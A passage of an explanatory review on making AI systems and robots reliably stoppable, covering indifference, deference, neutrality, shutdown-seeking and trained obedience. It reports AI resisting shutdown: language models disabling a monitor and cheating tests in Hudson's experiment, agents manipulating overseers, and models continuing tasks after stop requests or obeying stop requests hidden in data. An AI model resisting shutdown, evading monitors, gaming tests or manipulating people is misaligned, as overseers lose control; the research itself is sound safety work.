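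The penalty does not cancel out as the fine for falling did, because it is part of the agent's normal goal and applies whether or not anyone presses the button. It makes the agent care about being able to shut down well, which goes beyond indifference. In the hospital, it could keep the robot's brakes working, but it would not get the wall button repaired, because it concerns only what the robot could do after a press reached it. Holtman's example of a button design, a loss-of-signal stop with encrypted permission messages, would cover that case, since the robot would treat a broken link as a press.

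The penalty also gave the agent a reason to make some, but not all, of its helpers stoppable. The agent could build a second assembly line whose controller either obeyed or ignored stop signals, and both versions took the same resources. With the credit alone, it was indifferent between the two, but adding the penalty made it choose the obedient one. It still had no reason to make an engine-only line stoppable, because its score after the button press counted only finished cars. The designer therefore still has to foresee everything that a proper shutdown should include.

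The credit also has to stay in place. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting it. In another of Holtman's simulations, a visitor offered the agent free petrol cars to remove its credit, and it agreed in exchange for six. With a 10,000-point penalty for changing its own reward, the agent required 5,006 cars. Holtman warns that too large a penalty would lead the agent to devote heavy resources to protection against giant meteorites. This matters for a robot whose planner can edit its own software, as the language model running the robot dog could.

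Holtman proved that the repaired design works in a large class of simulated worlds when the agent knows its world perfectly. Holtman also mentions later work describing an agent that provably meets all of these requirements but is still less corrigible than people would like.

### What the person needs to know

An indifferent robot does not try to stop people from noticing danger, but it does not help them notice it either. If a near miss takes ten minutes to report, the hospital robot saves time by not reporting it. The nurses then have less reason to press the button, even though the robot gains nothing from this.

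*Human Control* sets out three conditions that deal with this. The agent must be obedient, shutting down properly whenever someone asks. It must keep the human vigilant, so that they ask whenever a stop is needed. It must also be cautious, so that shutting it down never leaves people worse off than a neutral baseline. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, a robot could always be halfway up the stairs with an oxygen cylinder. An agent that meets all three conditions does people no harm on average.

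Indifference guarantees these conditions only under strong further assumptions, one of which is that an indifferent agent will leave the human vigilant. That assumption fails in an example from the paper's appendix, where an indifferent agent manipulates the human because doing so earns it a small reward. The agent then obeys every shutdown request, but the manipulated human sometimes fails to make one. The human's average payoff is −¼, whereas shutting the agent down at the start would have given 0.

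The paper also examines causal indifference, a variant Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent imagines two worlds, one in which the person asks it to stop and one in which they don't. It looks for the plan that does best across both, ignoring any influence the plan might have on which one occurs. The hospital robot would then have a reason to maintain its brakes and build stoppable helpers, because it needs both in the world where the person asks it to stop. It would still have no reason to report a near miss. In the appendix example, the causally indifferent agent manipulates the overseer as well.

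*Human Control* offers an algorithm that satisfies all three conditions by having the agent maximise its reward subject to them. But vigilance and caution both depend on what is truly good for the human, and a designer who could write that down could have the robot pursue it directly and would need a button much less. The paper suggests approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits or penalising actions with large, irreversible effects. It says some existing methods will probably fall short, because its guarantee requires the human to be vigilant with probability one.

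### Can anyone train a robot to be indifferent?

Armstrong's method starts by rewriting the AI's utility function, but a neural policy has no such function. Designers can only change the reward it learns from and hope it learns to act accordingly.

Designers could make a Q-learning robot indifferent to the button by changing how the program records a stop. When a person ends a run, the program would leave the end-of-run marker d at 0, so the learning target would still include the value of the next situation. That value is the robot's estimate of what it would have gained by carrying on, so including it is another form of Armstrong's credit.

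This works only if the credit is estimated accurately. If the credit is too low, the robot still has some incentive to avoid a stop, and if it is too high, the robot gains from being stopped. With a credit of 25 instead of 20, the robot would give up as many as 1.4 deliveries to raise its chance of a stop from 10 to 30 percent. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the designer must calculate the credit from the agent's own model of the world, even where that model is wrong, because the agent acts on what it expects.

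*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to build this into training. With every action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or refuse any stop or change of goal that people send through an approved channel. There is no penalty for refusing. A part of the network called a critic predicts how well each action would turn out under the original goal if the agent refused. The agent receives that prediction as its reward as soon as it chooses, plus a small bonus, δ, if it accepts. Later rewards don't count, so the agent has no future reward to lose by being stopped.

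For the hospital robot, the choices look like this:

| Choice | Original goal | Hudson's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Usual route, refuse stops | 20 | 20 |
| Service corridor, refuse stops | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Service corridor, accept stops | 19.11 | 19.5 + δ |
| Usual route, accept stops | 18 | 20 + δ |

Under the original goal, the robot would refuse to stop. An independent stop circuit makes refusal impossible, so only the last two rows remain, and the robot takes the corridor. Under Hudson's reward, it does best by taking the usual route and accepting the stop.

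Hudson trained agents in a modified off-switch gridworld with two interruption tiles, only one of which was an approved way to stop the agent. The agent was supposed to disable the unapproved tile and leave the approved one working. Agents trained with Hudson's reward usually did both. Agents almost never did both if they were forced to accept every approved stop, much as a stop circuit would force them, or if they received an extra reward for being stopped.

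In another experiment, three language models wrote code for tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. A monitor would shut them down if it detected them planning to cheat. When Hudson told the models that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73 percent of runs. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, the figure fell to 1 percent, but the models still cheated in about nine runs out of ten. Indifference should have this effect, making models easier to stop without making them more honest. However, these models only read a description of the goal and were not trained on it, and the arithmetic experiments showed how much such behaviour can depend on a prompt's wording.

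Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. Hudson proved that making the robot indifferent to the button need not reduce performance, at least until someone asks for a stop, but the proof covers agents that optimise perfectly. Hudson also acknowledges that the method does not discourage actions that prevent a stop at no loss to the robot, or that prevent one as an unintended side effect. An extension penalises the robot for creating helpers that resist correction, but the designer must already know which actions create them.

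Other researchers have tried to do without a credit. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks safety goals strictly above the task, so no number of deliveries can outweigh them. It proves that, over a single step, this agent leaves its predicted chance of a successful shutdown unchanged. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues train agents to be neutral about how long a run lasts, which is different from ranking a stopped run and a full one as equal.

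For a physical robot, the hardest part of Hudson's method may be training the critic, which has to predict what would happen if the robot refused to stop. Testing this with a real hospital robot would be unsafe. Hudson points out that accepting and refusing lead to the same outcomes when nobody asks for a stop, so the critic can learn from those runs. But those runs are a biased sample because they exclude the trips that staff stopped just before a collision. A robot trained this way would accept each stop in a crowded ward but keep going back there. A simulator could supply the missing collisions, but only if it modelled the nurses and patients well enough.

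## Can a robot be reliably stopped without being indifferent?

A robot can in principle be reliably stopped without being indifferent. It leaves its button alone if it gains nothing by avoiding a stop, and indifference is only one possible reason for that. It could treat a person's wish to stop it as evidence that stopping is better, or have no preference about how long it runs. It could also want people to shut it down, look only a short way ahead, or have a strong habit of obeying. Each of these can fail under conditions a working robot might well meet.

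### Letting the person decide

The best-known alternative to indifference is deference. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants whatever a person wants but is unsure what that is. The robot's score is whatever the result is worth to the person. The robot is considering an action whose value only the person knows, and it has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which scores 0; or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

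Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. The expected scores are:

Act: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2

Switch off: 0

Wait for a person who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by waiting. It loses nothing when the person presses the switch, because a person who never makes mistakes does so only when the action would have scored −12. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for such a person is never worse than the other two choices, whatever the robot believes. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out to be good or bad.

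Unlike an indifferent robot, this robot has a reason to keep its button working. The indifferent hospital robot ignored a broken wall button because dealing with it would have taken half a delivery. The robot in this example would give up as much as 4.8 points, the difference between waiting and acting, to have a working button.

That reason depends on the press carrying information about what the person wants. If people pressed the switch at random, the robot could do at least as well by choosing for itself whether to act or switch off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that their robot has no other way to find out what the person wants. If it had one, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

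### When the person makes mistakes

People sometimes stop a robot needlessly or let it carry on when they should not. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting scores

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 12 = 6 − 10.8e

This beats acting as long as e is below about 0.44, so the robot can tolerate a very unreliable supervisor. But the limit drops quickly as the robot becomes more confident that its action is good.

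| Confidence that the action is good | Act | Wait for an unerring person | Error rate below which waiting is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 6 | 44% |
| 80% | 5.6 | 8 | 23% |
| 95% | 8.9 | 9.5 | 6% |
| 99% | 9.78 | 9.9 | 1.2% |

If a robot is 95 percent confident that each of its actions is right, it expects a person who errs 6 percent of the time to stop 47 of every 1,000 actions rightly and 57 wrongly. It therefore expects most presses to be mistakes, and expects to do better by preventing anyone from pressing the button.

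Confidence matters less when the possible harm is severe. Suppose the robot is 99 percent sure that the action is good, but the bad outcome is worth −500 instead of −12, perhaps because the robot would crush someone. Waiting is now best as long as the person errs less than about a third of the time. A deferential robot can therefore accept stops in real emergencies while bypassing people over minor matters, provided that it can tell the two apart.

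Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, gave a more general formula that treats the two kinds of mistake separately. Waiting beats acting if the harm the person would prevent is greater than the value of the good work the person would stop by mistake. In the original example, that means

4.8 × (share of bad actions the person stops) > 6 × (share of good actions the person stops)

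A distracted nurse who misses half the dangers gives the robot no reason to avoid her, as long as she never stops it needlessly. Even if she missed every danger, waiting for her would be as good as acting without her. A jumpy nurse who stops the robot when there is no danger does give it a reason to avoid her, and so does any oversensitive equipment that safety engineers might add, if the robot cannot tell the equipment's false alarms from a person's decision.

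Sometimes a robot should not defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. This poses a problem for designers, because a robot with a poor opinion of adult staff would reason the same way about them.

A designer could try to keep the robot unsure of what the person wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that some uncertainty is necessary if the person is fallible, because a robot that is certain will disable its switch. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies becomes less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A hospital robot that had learned its rounds well would have good grounds for confidence, and so less reason to wait for a person's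 decision.

### Listening without obeying

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows how little human error can lead a robot to act without asking. An AI assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so it is 90 percent sure she would like it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob does better to book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent.

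Noise on the line or Alice misjudging her own wishes could produce that much error, and a better microphone would fix only the noise.

Rob would still be happy to hear Alice's answer. If 2 percent of her answers were misleading, it would listen and then book the hotel whatever she said. Neth uses this example to distinguish valuing information from deferring, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had treated as closely linked. The distinction matters for a robot with a stop circuit, which cannot register a press and then carry on. If it expects to disagree with the press, it has to prevent it by staying out of reach or keeping people from deciding to press.

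Neth also questions whether real AI systems would always value information. The standard proof assumes that the agent maximises its expected score and is certain it will update its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so real systems can only approximate it. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may also prefer not to learn something, because the evidence might mislead it.

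One reply is that Rob behaves sensibly, because if most of Alice's refusals are mistakes, overriding them serves her better. Neth accepts this when Rob's starting beliefs are reasonable, but points out that the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly. Now they have to give the robot the right starting beliefs about those preferences, which may be just as hard. The reply also does little to help a bystander at a stop button, who cannot check the robot's beliefs before pressing it.

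### When the robot knows something the person does not

Deference can break down even if nobody makes mistakes. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has some code for deleting a person's files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running. The assistant knows whether the code is for the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

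| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to answer without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so the person agrees. The average over all four cases is 1.

The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. Even though both want the same thing and reason perfectly, the best plan has the assistant bypass the person half the time.

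If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, the person could make every decision and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues proved that this works in general if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. But in some of their examples, giving the person more information or allowing limited communication makes the best assistant defer less often.

A nurse who sees a hospital robot heading for a patient has perhaps a second to decide whether to stop it. The robot could not pass on all the readings from its joints, cargo and cameras in that time, but it could at least display its next move, which would make a needless stop less likely.

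These models also assume that asking for a person's attention places no burden on them. When the robot in the earlier example is 95 percent confident, waiting for a person who never errs gains only 0.6 points, so asking is not worthwhile if the burden outweighs that gain. A stop button reduces this problem because the robot does not have to ask about each action, only stay where people can see it and stop it.

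### No preference about how long to run

Thornley instead proposes a robot that prefers more deliveries to fewer when two runs are the same length, but has no preference between runs of different lengths. His theorem about button-pressing concerns agents that prefer one outcome to the other, so it does not apply when this robot chooses between a short run and a long one.

Having no preference is different from ranking two runs as equal. Suppose the hospital robot ranked a run that staff stop after three deliveries as equal to a full run of 20. A run stopped after four deliveries would be slightly better than one stopped after three, so the robot would have to prefer it to the full run. Under Thornley's proposal, the robot has no preference between the stopped run and the full run, whether it is stopped after three deliveries or four. Philosophers call such preferences incomplete.

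Thornley proved that, under some further conditions, when such an agent is uncertain how long it will run, it works out how well each option would do for each possible run length, then adds up the results without regard to how likely each length is. Cullen and colleagues compare this to how a person might act if they were certain that nothing could change their chance of dying at any moment.

For the hospital robot, a run that staff stop before the first delivery scores 0:

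Usual route: 0 + 20 = 20

Service corridor: 0 + 19.5 = 19.5

The robot stays among the staff, as the indifferent robot did. It also does better than the indifferent robot on the stairs, where a stop would make it fall. The credit used to make a robot indifferent cancelled the designer's penalty of 1,000 points for a fall. Here the penalty survives, because the robot still cares how well a short run goes:

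Lift: 0 + 20 = 20

Stairs: −1,000 + 20.1 = −979.9

It therefore takes the lift. But the robot would take a new corridor that was both quicker and less supervised, because it only refuses to give something up to change its chance of being stopped. The proof also covers only choices between options that leave the same run lengths possible, so it does not show whether the robot would take a route where nobody could stop it.

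### Training a robot to have no preference

Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small gridworlds containing coins of different values. Each run ends after a set number of steps, and a button in the grid postpones the end. An ordinary agent learns to press the button whenever a longer run lets it collect more.

Their method puts the agent in the same grid 32 times in a row without letting it remember its earlier choices. The reward for a coin of value c is

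λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current run, a is the number of earlier runs of the length the agent has now chosen, and k is the number of lengths available. The constant λ was 0.9. The last part divides the coin's value by m, the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, so a perfect short run and a perfect long run count equally.

On the third run with two lengths available, an agent that had already chosen the long run twice would have its reward multiplied by 0.9 for choosing it again and by about 1.11 for choosing the short run. Since the agent cannot remember its earlier choices, its best strategy is to choose between the lengths at random and collect as much as possible in whichever it gets.

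They then tested the agents on 200 new gridworlds. Neutrality measures how evenly an agent divides its choices between run lengths. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split and 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length of its run.

| Learning algorithm | Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
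| PPO | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO | New | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C | New | 0.77 | 0.74 |

A neutrality of 0.75 means a split of roughly 79 to 21, so the agents still chose one length more often than the other. The rise in usefulness surprised the researchers, who suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from memorising the training grids.

They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on written choices between short and long runs. In the test that matters most for a stop button, they then asked the models whether they would accept a worse result for each run length in exchange for a better chance of a long run. Cullen and colleagues report that the average probability of accepting fell from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama. Accepting was the most likely answer on more than half the prompts before training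 and on 1 percent or fewer afterwards.

That is a real change, and the models had not seen questions of this type in training. But a robot that chose its routes with those probabilities would still take the detour about a quarter of the time. Llama also overgeneralized, becoming less likely to influence its shutdown even when doing so improved its results for every run length.

### Neutrality and useful work

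Thorstad objects that this definition of usefulness leaves out a large loss. Longer runs are often better because the agent gets more done, but a neutral agent ignores this benefit. In one of his examples, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button to gain three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, while a neutral agent presses it only some of the time and would do the same even if the longer run offered a thousand times as much. The neutral agent still gets the maximum usefulness score because each run is compared only with others of the same length.

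He likens its reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: you should keep the money because you would be better off with it whether or not you end up in jail. The argument fails because paying lowers your chance of going to jail.

This is a practical problem for a robot with a battery. Going to the charger takes time but lets the robot run longer. If training treats a flat battery as the end of a run, a neutral robot has no reason to spend that time and may stop in the middle of a corridor. A designer could count only stops by people as ending a run, but would then have to teach the robot the difference, including in cases such as when a porter switches it off because its battery is low.

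Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the word's everyday meaning. Thornley argues that neutral agents would still be useful in realistic settings, where they would behave like agents that cannot influence how long they run. The researchers plan to test this. Thornley's argument is plausible if other people charge and maintain the robot, but weaker if the robot has to do so itself.

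Like an indifferent robot, a neutral one could build helpers that resist being stopped. The researchers concede that their training does not rule this out. They expect the robot would at least not try to hide what it was doing, since secrecy would take resources.

### A robot that wants to be shut down

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose making shutdown the AI's only final goal. People would make shutdown hard to reach and offer it in exchange for useful work. One of their examples is a robot in a locked room, with a clearly marked shutdown button on the other side of the door. If the robot finds a way out, it presses the button and shuts down. Its goal therefore acts as a tripwire that disables the robot when it develops an ability its designers wanted to prevent.

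In "Shutdown-Seeking AI", Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson argue that the goal of being shut down is easier to specify than human welfare and easier to train than indifference, because a program can reward the robot for reaching the button. A robot with a production target might keep gathering resources to make sure it had met the target, but a robot that has shut down cannot.

The training could still go wrong. The robot might learn to value pressing the button rather than shutdown, and disconnect the button so it could keep pressing. Without barriers, a robot that had learned the intended goal would do no work. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that such an agent, designed by Martin and colleagues in 2016, would shut down immediately if it could.

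The main worry, which Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that an AI whose goal is to be shut down would manipulate people into doing it. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this is a problem of designing the barriers well. If an AI made disturbing pictures so that someone would turn it off, the designers could switch it off, learn from the failure and try again. They could also shut it down slowly, reducing its computing power until it could no longer misbehave, so that causing trouble would be a poor way to reach its goal.

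That reply works much better for software than for a heavy machine. Suppose the hospital robot can earn its shutdown by making 20 deliveries, which takes most of a day. It could get the same result in seconds by driving at a patient until a nurse hit the emergency stop. The designers would learn from this failure too, but possibly after an injury. They also can't delay the stop, because the nurse needs the robot to halt at once.

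A designer could arrange for the emergency stop to halt the body without counting as the shutdown the robot wants. The robot would then no longer gain by provoking a press. But each press would delay its deliveries, and therefore the shutdown it wants, so it would have a reason to avoid being stopped. To remove both incentives, the designer would have to make the robot indifferent between a press and carrying on.

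Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking AI only during development, then giving the finished system a different goal. This avoids the problem of a robot provoking nurses, but it leaves the working robot without the tripwire.

### Looking only a short way ahead

A robot with a short enough planning horizon has little to gain by avoiding a stop. With 20 deliveries ahead, the hospital robot stayed out of the service corridor when it counted each delivery at 80 percent of the one before. It would do the same with an endless queue, which would be worth five times the first delivery, less than the 6.125 times at which the detour becomes worthwhile. The same holds for any percentage below about 84.

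If the corridor lost the robot only a tenth of a delivery instead of half, the deliveries ahead would only have to be worth more than about 1.2, and a discount of 20 percent would be enough to make the detour worthwhile. A short horizon therefore works best alongside hardware that makes every detour lose the robot a large part of a delivery. At 80 percent, the robot would never give up more than about 0.4 of a delivery to take the corridor, compared with 1.6 for the robot that counts all 20 deliveries in full.

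A goal with a time limit is another way to shorten the horizon. Cullen and colleagues mention that Dalrymple proposed one in 2022 that would make an AI prefer to shut down once the period is over. Stopping the AI before then would still be a loss under its goal.

But longer tasks require the robot to look further ahead. At 80 percent per step, a result 20 steps away counts for about 1 percent of an immediate one, so the robot would have little reason to fetch a part it needed for a repair later in the day. To have it manage a whole shift, a company would have to raise that percentage or add a planner that looks further ahead. If the planner is a language model, it may have no discount setting at all, and a request to finish the round by evening gives it a reason to plan that far ahead.

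A short horizon does not prevent habits either. If people tend to stop the robot within a step or two of some place, even a very short-sighted learner can learn to stay away from it.

### A habit of obeying

The simplest alternative is to train the robot to stop when someone tells it to. A separate stop circuit will stop the robot once the button press registers, so this training matters most where stopping depends on software, as it did for the robot dog and the Siemens humanoid.

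*ShutdownMod* tested such obedience in seven recent language models. It inserted a request to stop partway through recordings of software work and asked the models to respond. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. In 63,000 tests, every model failed to comply at least once. The overall failure rate was 0.8 percent on one set of programming tasks, 1.4 percent in recorded sessions with real developers, and 3.6 percent on a set of command-line tasks.

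Those are good results for software, but a 0.8 percent failure rate means one failure in 125 requests, far more than would be acceptable in a fixed arm's stop circuit.

In 12 to 26 percent of the non-compliant responses, depending on the set of tasks, the model carried on because it put finishing the task first. When the model Kimi K3 was told to stop because its budget was nearly exhausted, it wrote that it had to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Models sometimes failed to stop even after confirming who had sent the request. In the developer sessions, 61 percent of the failures came after the signature check had succeeded.

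If unfinished work weakens obedience, obedience might get worse as tasks become longer. The evidence is mixed. On the programming tasks, non-compliance rose from 0.3 percent near the start of the recordings to 1.2 percent near the end, and in DeepSeek V4 Pro it rose from 1.6 to 6.1 percent. On the command-line tasks, it peaked around the middle and then fell. The tests measured position in a conversation, which is a rough guide to how much work remains.

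Further training can weaken the habit more directly. A robot learning longer jobs is rewarded for finishing them, so it loses that reward when it is stopped, unless the training program records the stop carefully. Developers can counter this by including stop requests throughout the training, especially late in long tasks.

Designers of an obedient robot must also decide whom it should obey. The model Fable 5 complied with every stop request on the command-line tasks when it could check the signature, but failed to comply with 23 percent when it could not. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with most genuine requests, but also obeyed 26 of the 32 that the researchers had hidden in files and other data. A robot's emergency stop has to work for a visitor as well as for the operator, so a robot that checked authority first would be dangerous. A wired button avoids this problem because only someone standing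 next to it can press it.

Even a robot that stops at every press can act beforehand to make a press less likely. The hospital robot could take the service corridor, where fewer people would press the button. The designer would also have to train it to stay within people's reach, and Thornley's doubts about training against particular tactics apply to that training too.

### What each approach asks of the robot

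| Approach | What the robot needs | What undermines it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Uncertainty about what people want, and trust in their judgement | Confidence, needless stops, private information | Proofs about simplified games |
| No preference about run length | Preferences only between runs of equal length | Tasks in which staying on is part of the job | Gridworlds and written choices for language models |
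| Wanting shutdown | Shutdown as its only final goal | A quick way to provoke a stop | Philosophical argument and theory |
| Short horizon | Little weight on later rewards | Long tasks, cheap detours | Theory, and robots built this way for other reasons |
| Trained obedience | A reliable habit of stopping | Unfinished work, unclear authority, further training | Language-model tests and a few robot trials |

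Cullen and colleagues note that many proposals for making AI accept shutdown are hard to build with machine learning or to test on today's systems. They name three with experimental support: safely interruptible algorithms, Hudson's method and Thornley's proposal. Their own experiments used gridworlds and text, so they did not cover physical risks such as a robot blocking a doorway or falling on someone.

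Short horizons and obedience have at least appeared in physical machines. The car that learned to follow a lane had a short horizon, but because a driver was at the wheel, the experiment didn't test whether a short horizon stops a robot from avoiding people. The robot dog experiment came closer to a test, but Palisade Research's reported results for an explicit instruction to allow shutdown come only from the simulated dog.
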